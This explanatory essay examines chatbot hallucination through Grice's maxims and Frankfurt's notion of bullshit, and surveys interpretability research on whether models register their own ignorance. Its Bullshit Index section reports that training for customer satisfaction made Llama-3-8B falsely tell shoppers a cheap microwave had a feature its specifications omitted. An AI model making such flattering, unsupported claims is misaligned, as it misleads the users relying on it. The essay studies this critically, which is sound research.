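Gunlogson notes that quality also differs from the other maxims in being the only one a speaker can easily break without anyone noticing. Listeners can see when an answer is irrelevant, rambling or too short, but they usually cannot see whether the speaker believes it or has any evidence for it. This matters for chatbots because users can tell at once that an answer is too long, but they cannot tell from the answer alone whether "1928" came from a town history or a guess.

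### Belief and evidence

Grice's maxim of quality contains two rules. The first, "Do not say what you believe to be false", makes sense only for a speaker with beliefs. The second, "Do not say that for which you lack adequate evidence", is easier to apply to a machine, because someone else can compare the statement with the sources the machine had.

*Language Models in Dialogue* (Miehling, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024), an IBM Research paper that proposes maxims for chatbots, draws a similar distinction. It calls an answer truthful if it agrees with the facts, and honest if it agrees with what the speaker believes. Evans and colleagues argued in 2021 that AI systems should be judged on truthfulness, which avoids having to decide whether they have beliefs. Miehling and colleagues ask for honesty as well, because several studies had by then found internal states in language models that work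 somewhat like beliefs. But they left honesty out of their experiment because it was too complicated to evaluate.

An answer can be truthful and honest without being supported by evidence. A lucky guess is truthful, and it need not contradict anything the speaker believes. Miehling and colleagues combine truth and evidence in one requirement, that an answer be "factual and supported by adequate evidence whenever possible". A grader who follows it has to decide how to treat an answer that meets only one of the two conditions.

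The evidence rule is also hard to apply. A grader can check whether the web pages a chatbot retrieved support its answer, but may not have access to the training text when the chatbot answers from what it learned in training. How much evidence is adequate also depends on the situation. *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2022) cites the philosopher Heather Douglas on how much evidence scientists should demand before they declare a chemical toxic. If they demand a lot, they will rarely call a safe chemical toxic, which benefits its makers, but they will more often clear a harmful one. The right standard, and therefore the threshold $t$, depends on which mistake would be worse.

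### Which rule a hallucination breaks

An ordinary hallucination breaks Grice's maxim against saying things without adequate evidence. When the model writes "1928" without any information about the Ardle Bay library, it lacks adequate evidence for that year, whether or not it has beliefs.

It is much less clear that the answer breaks the belief rule. The 26% probability the model gave "1928" measures how likely the token is to come next in a text, not confidence in a claim, so it doesn't establish that the model believed the answer to be false. Even a person who guesses with 26% confidence often has no settled belief either way. Gunlogson, for example, describes Bob as agnostic about Cannes.

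A lucky guess also breaks Grice's evidence rule. If the random draw produces "1931", the answer is true but no better supported than "1928" was. The rule therefore fits the definitions of hallucination that require answers to be supported, and gives a reason for them. Someone who relies on a speaker needs to know that the next answer will also be good, and a lucky guess doesn't show that.

In the reverse case, suppose a chatbot finds a normally reliable web page that misprints the year 1931 as 1913, and repeats the error. A person who did the same would have broken neither rule. By Grice's later remark, they would still have failed to give any information, so a speaker can follow the maxim of quality and leave the listener misinformed. The person would have lacked adequate evidence if the page was plainly unreliable, or if a second page in the search results gave the right year. The legal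 research tool that relied on an overruled abortion decision had a real source, but not adequate evidence of what the law was at the time.

Requested fiction breaks neither rule, although almost everything in it may be false. If a user asks for a story in which a duke opens the Ardle Bay library in 1820, nobody takes the story as a factual report. Gunlogson says that storytelling suspends the usual assumption that speakers believe what they say, and that no other maxim can be suspended in this way. A story still has to hold together, and readers still draw the usual inferences. If a genie offers the hero three wishes, they assume he gets exactly three. Metaphor doesn't break the rules either. For example, "You are the cream in my coffee" is literally false but misleads nobody. An automatic checker that compared every sentence with the facts would wrongly count fiction and metaphor as hallucinations.

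The suspension ends when the user asks whether there really was a duke. It does not apply when a user asks for a biography or a list of references and the chatbot invents one, because that user has not agreed to fiction. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention a related worry, that calling an exchange creative could become a way to evade norms of truthfulness.

### Lying and Frankfurt's concept of bullshit

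Philosophers usually define lying as saying something one believes to be false in order to make someone else believe it. Lying therefore breaks Grice's rule against saying what one believes to be false, and a chatbot without beliefs cannot lie.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" for a different fault. Suppose a visitor asks a tour guide in Ardle Bay when the library opened, and the guide, who has no idea, says "1928" to keep the tour moving. He is bullshitting, because he does not care whether his answer is right and hides this by speaking as though he knew. He would still be bullshitting if he had happened to give the correct year, 1931. A guide who knew the correct year and said "1928" would be lying, but this guide has no view about the year.

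The Language Log blog post *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes the passage in which Frankfurt distinguishes lying from bullshit. A liar misrepresents the facts or his beliefs about them, but a bullshitter need only misrepresent what he is up to. Frankfurt also thought that bullshit is unavoidable whenever circumstances require people to talk about things they do not know. Tests that give a model no credit for saying "I don't know" come close to creating those circumstances.

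### The argument that ChatGPT's output is bullshit

The Language Log post is about a 2024 paper of the same name by Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow. They count any utterance as bullshit if the speaker is indifferent to whether it is true. They call it hard bullshit if the speaker also intends to mislead the audience about what he or she is up to, as the tour guide does, and soft bullshit if there is no such intention. Their argument that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit goes roughly like this:

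1. An utterance is bullshit if whoever produces it is indifferent to whether it is true.
2. Either ChatGPT has intentions or it has none.
3. If it has none, it does not intend to say what is true, and so it is indifferent to truth.
4. If it has intentions, they follow from its design, which is to produce convincing text and not accurate text, so it is again indifferent to truth.
5. So everything ChatGPT writes is bullshit, including the true parts.

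Hicks, Humphries and Slater anticipate the objection that a rock also has no intentions, yet nobody calls it a bullshitter. They answer that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text that looks like factual claims.

This answer fails to defend the third premise, because it would also make the database program's correct answer about the symbol for gold soft bullshit. That program never guesses, but it too has no intentions and produces text that looks like factual claims. If the program is exempt because its designers built it to give true answers, then the design matters rather than the missing intentions. The argument then depends entirely on the fourth premise's claim that ChatGPT is designed to produce convincing text rather than to be accurate.

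The case for hard bullshit depends on more assumptions. Hicks, Humphries and Slater suggest that ChatGPT's function is to imitate a human speaker, and that a function acquired through training might count as something like an intention. ChatGPT would then be trying to pass for an ordinary conversational partner, and so would mislead people about what it was doing. They admit that this depends on controversial views about minds. The argument also fits current chatbots rather badly, since many readily say they are AI systems. A student who hands in a chatbot's essay as their own is a clearer case of hard bullshit, but there the student misleads the reader, not the chatbot.

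### Whether post-training makes a difference

The claim that chatbots are not designed to be accurate describes pretraining fairly well but finished chatbots poorly. In post-training, human raters mark down answers they recognise as false, and developers train models on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater can reply that good human bullshit also contains a lot of truth, because truth is convincing. A model with no concern for accuracy could still be right more often than chance, because people write more true sentences than false ones about most subjects. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who cites only a chatbot's high score.

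Total indifference to truth does not explain why GPT-5-mini, when it was free to abstain on SimpleQA, mostly declined questions it would have got wrong.

Even if a model does not care about truth and responds only to rewards, its answers can depend on the facts when raters check them. A student who finds history boring may learn the dates only to pass the exam, but her answers depend on the facts because the examiner checks them, and nobody would call her correct answers bullshit. If the examiner stopped checking and gave marks for confident prose, they might well become bullshit. A chatbot's raters can check some answers and not others. It is therefore misleading to call all of its output indifferent to truth, though its training may not have made its answers about an obscure acronym or a stranger's birthday depend on the facts. Experimenters have begun to measure how far a model's claims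 depend on what it internally treats as true.

The practical part of the argument is also much less convincing now. Hicks, Humphries and Slater thought the word "hallucination" encouraged a false hope that connecting chatbots to real sources would solve the problem. Doing so has not solved it, but has reduced it considerably.

### Judging the output instead

David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan replied in 2025 that the word "bullshit" should describe what a chatbot writes, not the process that produces it. The philosopher Jeremy Wyatt sets out their reasons in *Output first*, a set of slides for a talk. Gunkel and Coghlan agree that chatbots sometimes produce bullshit, but they think models tuned for correctness appear to track the truth, so indifference to the truth cannot explain the bullshit these models still produce. They also object to comparing chatbots with human bullshitters, who could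 care about the truth but don't, because it is highly contentious whether a language model could care about anything.

Their third reason is that Hicks, Humphries and Slater do not distinguish good answers from bad ones. Wyatt illustrates this with two cases. In one, ChatGPT lists five recent articles on theories of truth, none of which exists. In the other, Claude reads a draft paper and finds real flaws that its author had missed. People would naturally call the list bullshit but not the review, yet the argument from indifference applies to both.

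Gunkel and Coghlan list typical flaws of bullshit, such as falsity, exaggeration and false profundity, but according to Wyatt they do not define it in detail. He develops a definition using an example from the philosopher Florian Cova. A tourist in Nice orders "the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence" and gets sardines in oil. The name is bullshit, even though whoever wrote the menu chose it to fit the dish, and an experienced diner might have guessed what it meant. So bullshit does not require indifference to truth. Wyatt proposes that an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it furthers none of the inquiry's aims.

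This definition separates the invented articles from the useful review, but it works less well for the library example. An honest and careful repetition of the misprinted "1913" would be bullshit because it does nothing to help someone find out when the library opened, while the lucky "1931" would not be, because it gives them the right year. Wyatt could reply that inquiry aims at knowledge and not just a true answer, and he does list weak evidence among the features that make an assertion more likely to be bullshit. But a reader cannot tell from "1931" alone that the evidence was weak. Finding that out requires looking at how the answer was produced, which the focus on output was supposed to avoid.

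The evidence rule handles these cases better than either kind of definition. The lucky guess and the five invented articles break the rule, while the careful copy does not. Unlike the argument from indifference, the rule also allows for a chatbot that answers one question well and the next one badly.

### Whether a chatbot asserts anything

Grice's maxims and Frankfurt's concept of bullshit both concern speakers who say things. Some philosophers doubt that a chatbot says anything, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument that chatbots lack the necessary intentions would, if correct, mean that a chatbot cannot say anything.

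Asserting something means, at the least, presenting it as true and committing oneself to it. Gunlogson discusses the sentence "The cat is outside, though I don't believe that it is," which shows how strong this commitment is. Both halves could be true at once, but nobody can sensibly say the whole sentence. Grice held that a speaker who says that the cat is outside expresses the belief that it is, and so cannot deny having that belief in the same sentence.

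Readers hold chatbots to the same standard. A chatbot that wrote "The library opened in 1931, though I don't believe that it did" would baffle its user, whereas "though I'm not certain" would be clear. This shows that people take a chatbot's answers as assertions, but not that the chatbot has any belief to express or can be committed to anything. A person who repeatedly asserts falsehoods loses the trust of others and may have to answer for the consequences, but if a chatbot does so, any consequences fall on the company that runs it.

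Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stay neutral on whether AI systems could have minds but classify some AI output as assertive. If a user asks about the weather in London and an assistant replies "It's raining", the reply is true or false depending on whether it is raining there. They are more doubtful about other kinds of utterance. "I'm so angry right now" seems to require a mind with feelings, and a promise to help if the user's bicycle breaks down means little from a system that may not remember the promise and cannot repair a bicycle.

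Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot Apologies*, describe hallucinations more cautiously, as outputs that look like assertions but have no connection to the truth. "No connection" is right for some inventions but too strong for others. The four years the model considered for the Ardle Bay library were all reasonable for a small-town library, so they depended partly on facts about such libraries.

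Alternatively, the company may be making the assertion, as a railway company does through an automatic station announcement. But nobody at a chatbot company has seen most of the answers, and companies commonly warn users that a chatbot can make mistakes. This warning can't mean that every answer should be read as fiction, since people would then have no reason to ask factual questions. It gives users a reason to be less confident in general, but doesn't identify which answers to doubt.

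We can apply the evidence rule without settling who is asserting what by restating it as a requirement on the text: a statement that a system presents as fact, in reply to a factual question, should have adequate support. The belief rule cannot be restated this way, because without a believer there is no belief for the statement to contradict.

### Maxims written for chatbots

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think Grice's maxims are a good starting point for designing chatbots but say "the maxims alone are not enough". What counts as following them depends on the purpose of the conversation, and this varies more for the maxim of quality than for the maxim of quantity. A scientific paper needs evidence for nearly every claim, but two scientists discussing what to study next may usefully exchange hunches. Political discussion depends on sincerity and civility as well as factual accuracy. A storyteller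 may ignore the facts.

One of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's examples is Galactica, a model that Meta released in November 2022 to help scientists write and summarise papers. Meta had trained it on 48 million scientific articles, textbooks and other sources, but withdrew the public demonstration after three days because the model produced incorrect, racist and sexist text. Training on scientific text was evidently not enough to make Galactica follow scientific standards of evidence. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't offer a method for achieving this, and they describe their own account of each field's standards as impressionistic.

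Miehling and colleagues keep Grice's four groups, slightly reworded, and add two maxims. Benevolence requires a chatbot not to be rude or harmful, or to go along with harmful requests. Transparency requires it to be open about the limits of its knowledge, what it can and cannot do, and any subjects it will not discuss.

Grice would probably not have objected to benevolence, but he would have kept it separate from his own maxims. He left out "Be polite" and other social and moral maxims that people also follow, because they are not specific to the exchange of information. Transparency is closer to his concerns. Miehling and colleagues introduced it partly because tuning discourages models from saying "I don't know". When Google tuned its model LaMDA, human raters often marked down "I don't know" as a reply to "What is your favorite island in the world?", although a language model presumably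 has no favourite island.

An explicit rule to state the limits of one's knowledge is useful for a chatbot, even if it would be redundant for a cooperative person. In Grice's example, the evidence rule stops a speaker from naming a town without evidence, but the listener learns that the speaker is ignorant only by assuming that he would have named the town if he could. Users cannot assume this about a chatbot, which may give a vague answer when it has more information and an exact one when it has none.

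Miehling and colleagues tested whether language models could recognise violations of their maxims, rather than whether chatbots follow them. They reasoned that a model cannot reliably follow a rule it misinterprets. They had three open models label replies in 1,000 conversations and compared the labels for 50 of those conversations with their own. The models often confused one maxim with another. In one conversation, a user asks which wires to cut to interfere with a car engine, and the assistant explains how. The reply was harmful but on topic, yet Llama-3-70B marked it as off-topic on the grounds that damaging an engine might be harmful or illegal.

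These models date from 2023 and 2024, and 50 conversations are a small sample, so the result is weak evidence of how well current models would do. It does show a risk in using one model to grade another's truthfulness, since a grader that marks an answer down for some other reason may also mark it as false.

Miehling and colleagues also point out that disclaimers such as "As an AI language model" can frustrate users who want a straight answer. Putting a disclaimer on every answer does not help users much, because it does not distinguish answers with evidence behind them from answers without it. Likewise, a vague answer such as "Somewhere in the South of France" is informative about what the speaker knows only because he would have named the town if he had known it.

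## Do models register what they do not know?

Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that ChatGPT is indifferent to truth. Their claim is partly about what it takes to have a mind, which experiments cannot settle, but part of it can be tested. An indifferent speaker talks the same way whether or not he has grounds for what he says. Researchers can therefore look for something inside a language model that differs between facts it has learned and claims it makes up, and then check whether its answers vary with that difference.

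GPT-5-mini's tendency to decline SimpleQA questions it would have got wrong suggests that there is some signal in the model of what it does not know. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, describe two early attempts to find such a signal. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) showed that models could estimate how reliable their own answers were. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a classifier on a model's internal state, and it distinguished true statements from false ones better than the model's output probabilities did. Later work has not fully supported the claim in their title, *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*.

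### Reading truth from activations

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something from these activations, such as whether a statement is true. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) compares probing to decoding a brain scan, except that researchers can record every artificial neuron exactly.

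Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use a typical recipe. They give a model labelled sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." and record the activations $h$ at the final full stop. They subtract the average activations $\mu$ of the training sentences, and the probe computes

$$p(\text{true}) = \sigma\big(w \cdot (h-\mu)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

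Training adjusts the weights $w$ so that true sentences get high values and false ones get low values. If a layer had only two numbers, with $h-\mu = (2, -1)$ and $w = (1, 0.5)$, the weighted sum would be 1.5 and the probe would give the sentence an 82% probability of being true. In Llama-3.1-8B, the sum runs over 4,096 numbers.

Researchers usually score a probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports scores of at least 0.998 on simple statements about capitals, chemical symbols, authors and planets, half of them with a wrong answer such as "Berlin" for the capital of France. But these facts appear many times in training data, so the result is weak evidence of how well probes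 work when a model makes up a fact it has not learned, such as a person's birthday.

Even a very accurate probe may be detecting something other than truth. Poulis and colleagues trained one on plain sentences about cities. In some early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, it was almost perfect on similar sentences but scored close to 0 on negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia." It had learned a pattern that matches truth only in sentences without "not". The problem went away in the middle layers, but probes remained less reliable for statements that required counting or multi-step arithmetic.

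Hewitt and Liang (2019), cited in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), raise a more general objection. A probe's high accuracy alone does not establish that a model represents a property, because the probe may have learned to work out the property from other information. A probe also cannot show whether the model uses the information the probe detects.

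### Recall instead of truth

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested probes on models' own mistakes. They had Llama-3-8B and a Mistral model complete 12,293 factual sentences, then blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the position where the model produces its answer. If this changed the model's output probabilities a lot, the answer had depended on what the model associated with the name.

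Some wrong answers passed this test. A model may write that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often occur together. Other wrong answers depended little on the person's name. A model that has learned nothing about a Brenda Johnston may give her birthplace as Portland only because Portland is a city. The table shows how well three signals separated each kind of error from correct answers in Llama-3-8B, measured by AUROC.

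| Signal | Errors like "Portland" | Errors like "Chicago" |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's activations | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability the model gave its answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Cheang and colleagues conclude that the activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether it is right. The last row supports this conclusion, because page views contain no information about the model's internal state but could be used to detect invented answers nearly as well as the probe. Much of the probe's signal may therefore reflect how well known the subject is.

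*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) also finds a difference between facts a model knows and facts it doesn't. The signal of truthfulness depends mostly on information flowing from the question to the answer when the model knows the relevant fact, and comes from patterns in the answer it has already generated when it doesn't.

Errors like "Chicago" were less common than errors like "Portland" (1,406 against 7,381), but they made up 14% of answers about the most popular subjects and only 1% of answers about the least popular. They are also harder to prevent by training a model to refuse. After fine-tuning on examples of errors like "Portland", Llama-3-8B refused 82% of new questions of that type, while fine-tuning on errors like "Chicago" led it to refuse only 33% of new questions of that type. The "Portland" fine-tuning also made it refuse 29.5% of questions it had previously answered correctly.

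### Familiar and unfamiliar names

If activations reflect recall, they might also contain a signal for whether a name is familiar. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for one in Google's small Gemma 2 models using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many features in the dictionary correspond to recognisable concepts.

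They tested the models on basketball players, films, cities and songs. An item counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then searched for features that were active on one group but not the other in all four categories. One feature responds to known items such as "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", and another to unknown ones such as "Wilson Brown", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

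To test whether these features affect answers, Ferrando and colleagues used steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature to the activations while the model runs. When they added the unknown-item feature, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown items. Steering could also make it refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-item feature made it invent details about Wilson Brown, a made-up player it had declined to discuss without steering. The features came from the base model, so post-training seems to have connected refusal to an existing signal of familiarity.

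They also found a separate feature in a chat model that was more active before wrong answers than before correct ones. In ordinary text, it responds to statements such as that a fire's cause is still under investigation. It predicted errors with an AUROC of about 0.73, which is useful but far from reliable.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model continued the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". When a user asked in a conversation which sport Batkin plays, it replied that it could find no definitive record of him. The researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that the conversation format seems to activate by default. Familiar names activate "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features.

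| Question | Default refusal | Claude 3.5 Haiku's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan's sport | Suppressed | Basketball |
| Michael Batkin's sport | Stays on | Declines to answer |
| A paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors | Stays on | Declines to answer |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher | Partly suppressed | Names a famous paper he did not write |

The model should have refused the Karpathy question. It had learned enough about him to weakly activate some of the "known answer" features, though it could not name one of his papers. When Lindsey and colleagues turned those features down far enough, it refused. When they turned the same features up for Batkin, it named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. On this account, hallucination is most likely when the model recognizes a name but lacks the particular fact, and obscure but real items may be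 riskier than invented ones.

Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also had to push features well beyond their normal strength, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. They take this as a sign that they found only part of the mechanism.

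### Natural values and strong pushes

A very strong push can activate parts of a network that normally play no role in the behaviour. In the Gemma experiments, the added feature was about twice as large as the activations it was added to. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, repeated the steering on Gemma 2 2B and got the same strong effect. They then tried a gentler test. They took the value that a feature actually had on a question about an unknown item and copied it into a matching question about a known one. They measured the effect as

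$$\rho = \frac{\text{abstention on known items after copying} - \text{abstention before}}{\text{abstention on unknown items} - \text{abstention on known items}}$$

Suppose a model abstains on 10% of questions about known items and 60% of questions about unknown ones. If copying the feature raises abstention on known items to 12%, then $\rho = 2/50$, or 4%. A feature that carried the whole decision would score 100%. Che and Li found that copying either of the published features transferred only a small fraction of the difference. The test did detect the effect of a separate direction that controls refusals, so it was not simply too weak to detect anything.

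This undermines the idea of a single switch, at least in Gemma, though familiarity may still influence refusal. Che and Li also tested a broader direction, the difference between the average activations for known and unknown items. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying this direction had a strong effect but removing it had a weak one, as one would expect if other parts of the network carry the same information.

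### Signals too weak to change the answer

The gap between an internal signal and an answer also appears at the moment a model starts to write. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, compared the raw score $z$ of the likeliest token that would begin an answer with that of the likeliest token that would begin an abstention:

$$\Delta = z_{\text{answer}} - z_{\text{abstain}}$$

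If $\Delta$ is negative, the model leans towards abstaining. Across ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the sign of $\Delta$ matched what the model then did about 98% of the time. $\Delta$ was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, with an average AUROC of 0.81. Even so, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

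Nguyen and colleagues traced $\Delta$ to a small set of components. Those in earlier layers push towards an answer, and those in later layers counteract this, often too weakly. A small classifier that read these components directly made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did. So on average the components hold information about answerability that the models fail to use, though it may have been missing for any particular question they got wrong. Many of the questions tested whether a passage contained the answer, rather than whether the model could recall an obscure fact.

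Sometimes a model that answers wrongly still contains evidence for the right answer. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, asked models factual questions and decoded their middle layers. In a substantial share of failures, the first token of the correct answer scored above other answers of the same kind, such as other cities, but a different token ranked first in the final output. Boosting the correct token to its usual level in successful answers made it rank first in most of these models' failures, but most of the full answers were still wrong. Ruscio and Thompson therefore say only that the answer was decodable, not that the model knew or believed it.

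Detecting an error is also much easier than correcting it. Roy and colleagues steered seven small models along the direction that their probes associated with hallucination, and this corrected none of the models' wrong answers. That is unsurprising where a model never learned the fact, because a signal that the fact is missing does not contain the fact. In the five largest of these models, the probability of the output predicted errors better than the probe did, but the probe could flag a question before the model had written anything.

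### The Bullshit Index

None of these experiments measures indifference directly. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, try to do so by comparing what a model claims with what it seems to believe. Let $p$ be the probability the model gives to a statement when a researcher asks it separately whether the statement is true. Let $y$ be 1 if the model tells the user that the statement is true and 0 if it says it is false. The Bullshit Index is

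$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r|, \qquad r = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma_p}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between belief and claim, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average beliefs behind "true" and "false" claims, $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation of the beliefs, and $q$ is the share of "true" claims. For example, three shop assistants might tell customers whether four televisions have a certain feature.

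| Television | Belief that it has the feature | Sincere assistant | Liar | Indifferent assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | Yes | No | Yes |
| B | 0.8 | Yes | No | No |
| C | 0.2 | No | Yes | No |
| D | 0.1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Correlation** | | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0 |
| **Bullshit Index** | | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |

The liar scores as low as the sincere assistant because his claims also depend on his beliefs, although he says the opposite of what he believes. This follows Frankfurt's distinction between lying and bullshit. A sincere assistant with false beliefs would also score low, since the index ignores whether the beliefs are right. If an assistant says "yes" about every television, as an indifferent salesman might, the correlation is undefined because there are no "no" claims for comparison.

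Liang and colleagues tested models in an imaginary online shop. A customer sees the prices of three products and asks for a particular feature, and the assistant also has a list of specifications. For the cheapest product, the researchers listed the feature as present, listed it as absent or did not mention it. They compared Llama-3-8B before and after training with human feedback aimed at immediate user satisfaction. The table shows how often the model told the customer that the cheapest product had the feature.

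| What the specifications said | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature not mentioned | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

In one case a customer wanted a microwave with a quick-start button. The specifications for the cheapest model did not mention one. Before training, the assistant pointed this out. After training, it said that all three microwaves had the button and recommended the cheapest. The older Llama-2-7B changed in much the same way, and its unsupported positive claims about unmentioned features rose from 22.3% to 79.1%.

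The Bullshit Index rose by about 0.29 after the training. Liang and colleagues infer that the model became less committed to reporting its beliefs, rather than much more confused about the products. This inference fits the claims about absent features, where the answer was in the prompt. It is less secure for unmentioned features, because the question used to measure belief allowed only "yes" or "no", so the model could not report that the specifications left the matter open.

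*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that training on human preferences makes models indifferent to truth, because it rewards fluency, helpfulness and tone, none of which measures whether a statement is true. The argument fits the shop well, since a customer who sees only prices cannot give a lower rating for a false claim about a button. It is too sweeping for post-training in general, where raters can check some of the answers.

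The shop results come from two small, old models whose training rewarded only satisfaction, so the 84.5% is not an estimate of how often current chatbots do this. Inferring belief from the probability of a single token is also crude, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge. On another test, they report index values of 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o, but the correlations printed beside them, −0.48 and −0.13, would give 0.52 and 0.87, so at least one set of figures must be wrong.

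Human raters also disagreed about much of what the study calls bullshit. When they judged whether answers contained empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims or paltering (misleading someone with true statements), their agreement was between 0.03 and 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This casts doubt on the study's findings about those four styles. The shop figures are not affected in the same way, because they only required a language model to identify what the assistant had claimed about one feature.

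### Mistake, guess or bullshit

"Barack Obama was born in Chicago" is best called a mistake. The model recalls a real association between Obama and Chicago but uses it wrongly, and its activations look much as they do when it answers correctly. Calling this bullshit would suggest that the model produced the answer despite an internal sign of error, and probes find little evidence of one. The invented Karpathy paper is a different kind of mistake, in which the model recognizes a person and answers as if it had also learned about his work.

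"Pickleball" is a guess, and so is "1928" for the library in Ardle Bay. Whether such a guess is also bullshit depends on what happened inside the model. The comparison with Frankfurt's bullshitter is fair if the model had a signal of unfamiliarity that could have stopped the answer, but training had taught it to answer anyway. The comparison is much weaker if only a researcher's probe could extract that signal. Hicks, Humphries and Slater would call the guess soft bullshit in either case, but their label does not distinguish a fault that better training could fix from a lack of knowledge.

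The word best fits the microwave answer, because the specifications were in the prompt, the same model had correctly reported the gap before training, and rewards for pleasing customers then changed what it said.

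## Relevance, and what listeners take an answer to imply

The false claim about the microwave's quick-start button was on topic. The customer had asked for that feature, and if the claim had been true, no answer would have been more useful. Readers depend on Grice's maxim of relation, "Be relevant", whenever they take an answer to mean more than it literally says.

### The garage round the corner

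In an example from Grice, a driver standing beside a stranded car says that he is out of petrol, and a passer-by replies, "There is a garage round the corner." The reply does not mention petrol or opening hours. But the driver assumes that it is relevant, and he can work out the rest:

1. The passer-by has said that there is a garage nearby and seems to be trying to help.
2. The remark would be irrelevant unless he thought that the garage might be open and have petrol to sell.
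3. He knows that the driver can see this, and he does nothing to stop him from thinking it.
4. So he has conveyed that the garage may be able to help.

This is an implicature. The driver will probably understand it at once, but Grice requires that a listener could in principle work it out by such an argument.

An implicature can be false even when the words are true. If the passer-by knows that the garage is shut, his sentence is still accurate, but he has sent the driver on a useless walk. A checker that compared the sentence with a map would find no error. Reiter proposes counting any statement that leads the reader to a false belief as an error, which would include this one. Speakers can cancel an implicature by adding, for example, "but I don't know if it's open".

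### Effects and effort

Grice admitted that he found it exceedingly difficult to say what relevance is and how it shifts during a conversation. The linguist Deirdre Wilson and the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber built a theory of communication on the idea. Their paper *Truthfulness and Relevance* (2002) defines information as more relevant, other things being equal, when a person gains more from it or needs less effort to process it. The gain is an improvement in knowledge, such as a new conclusion or the correction of an old belief.

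Suppose Peter feels unwell and sees a doctor, who could truthfully tell him any of three things. "You are ill" is relevant, but "You have flu" is more relevant because he can conclude more from it. "You have flu or 29 is the square root of 843" is less relevant than "You have flu". It supports the same conclusions, but Peter has to work out that the arithmetic is wrong before he can draw them.

Anyone who speaks to another person asks for attention, and so implies that the remark is worth hearing. According to Wilson and Sperber, listeners therefore consider interpretations in the order they come to mind and stop at the first that is relevant enough. When Lisa turns down her neighbour's invitation to supper by saying "I've eaten", he takes her to mean that she has had supper that evening. He never considers the literal meaning, that she has eaten something at some point in her life.

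### Loose talk and literal truth

Wilson and Sperber use this theory to argue that listeners expect relevance rather than literal truth. Their main evidence is loose talk. "The lecture starts at five o'clock" is strictly false if the lecture starts at 5.05, but it doesn't mislead a student. She can correctly work out when to leave the library and that she will have no time to shop afterwards. She has no reason to draw the false conclusion that the lecture will have begun by 5.01.

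By the standard of relevance, a loose statement is acceptable as long as the conclusions people bother to draw from it are true. This explains loose talk better than the idea that listeners expect approximate truth, within a margin that depends on the situation. For lecture times, the margin would have to be lopsided. Students don't mind if a five o'clock lecture starts a few minutes late, but they do mind if it starts early, and for the end of the lecture it is the other way round. Other loose talk has no margin at all. Someone with a cold who says "I need a Kleenex" will accept another brand of tissue, although another brand is not approximately a Kleenex.

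Experiments on telling the time support this view. Sperber, van der Henst and Carles (2002), in *Truthfulness and Relevance in Telling The Time*, studied how people in public places answer a stranger who asks for the time. People tended to give the exact minute or round to the nearest five minutes depending on how useful precision seemed. Even people with digital watches rounded, although reading out the exact time would have been easier.

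The definition of relevance already includes truth, so it is misleading to say that listeners expect relevance and not truth. Information adds to relevance only if it really improves the listener's knowledge. Wilson and Sperber say in a footnote that false information may seem relevant to someone who accepts it but does not contribute to relevance, and they conclude that listeners expect information that is relevant and therefore true. Grice could accept most of this, since his general rule was that speakers should try to make their whole contribution true, including what they imply. Loose talk shows that the literal truth of each sentence is the wrong test, but listeners still expect what the speaker conveys to be true.

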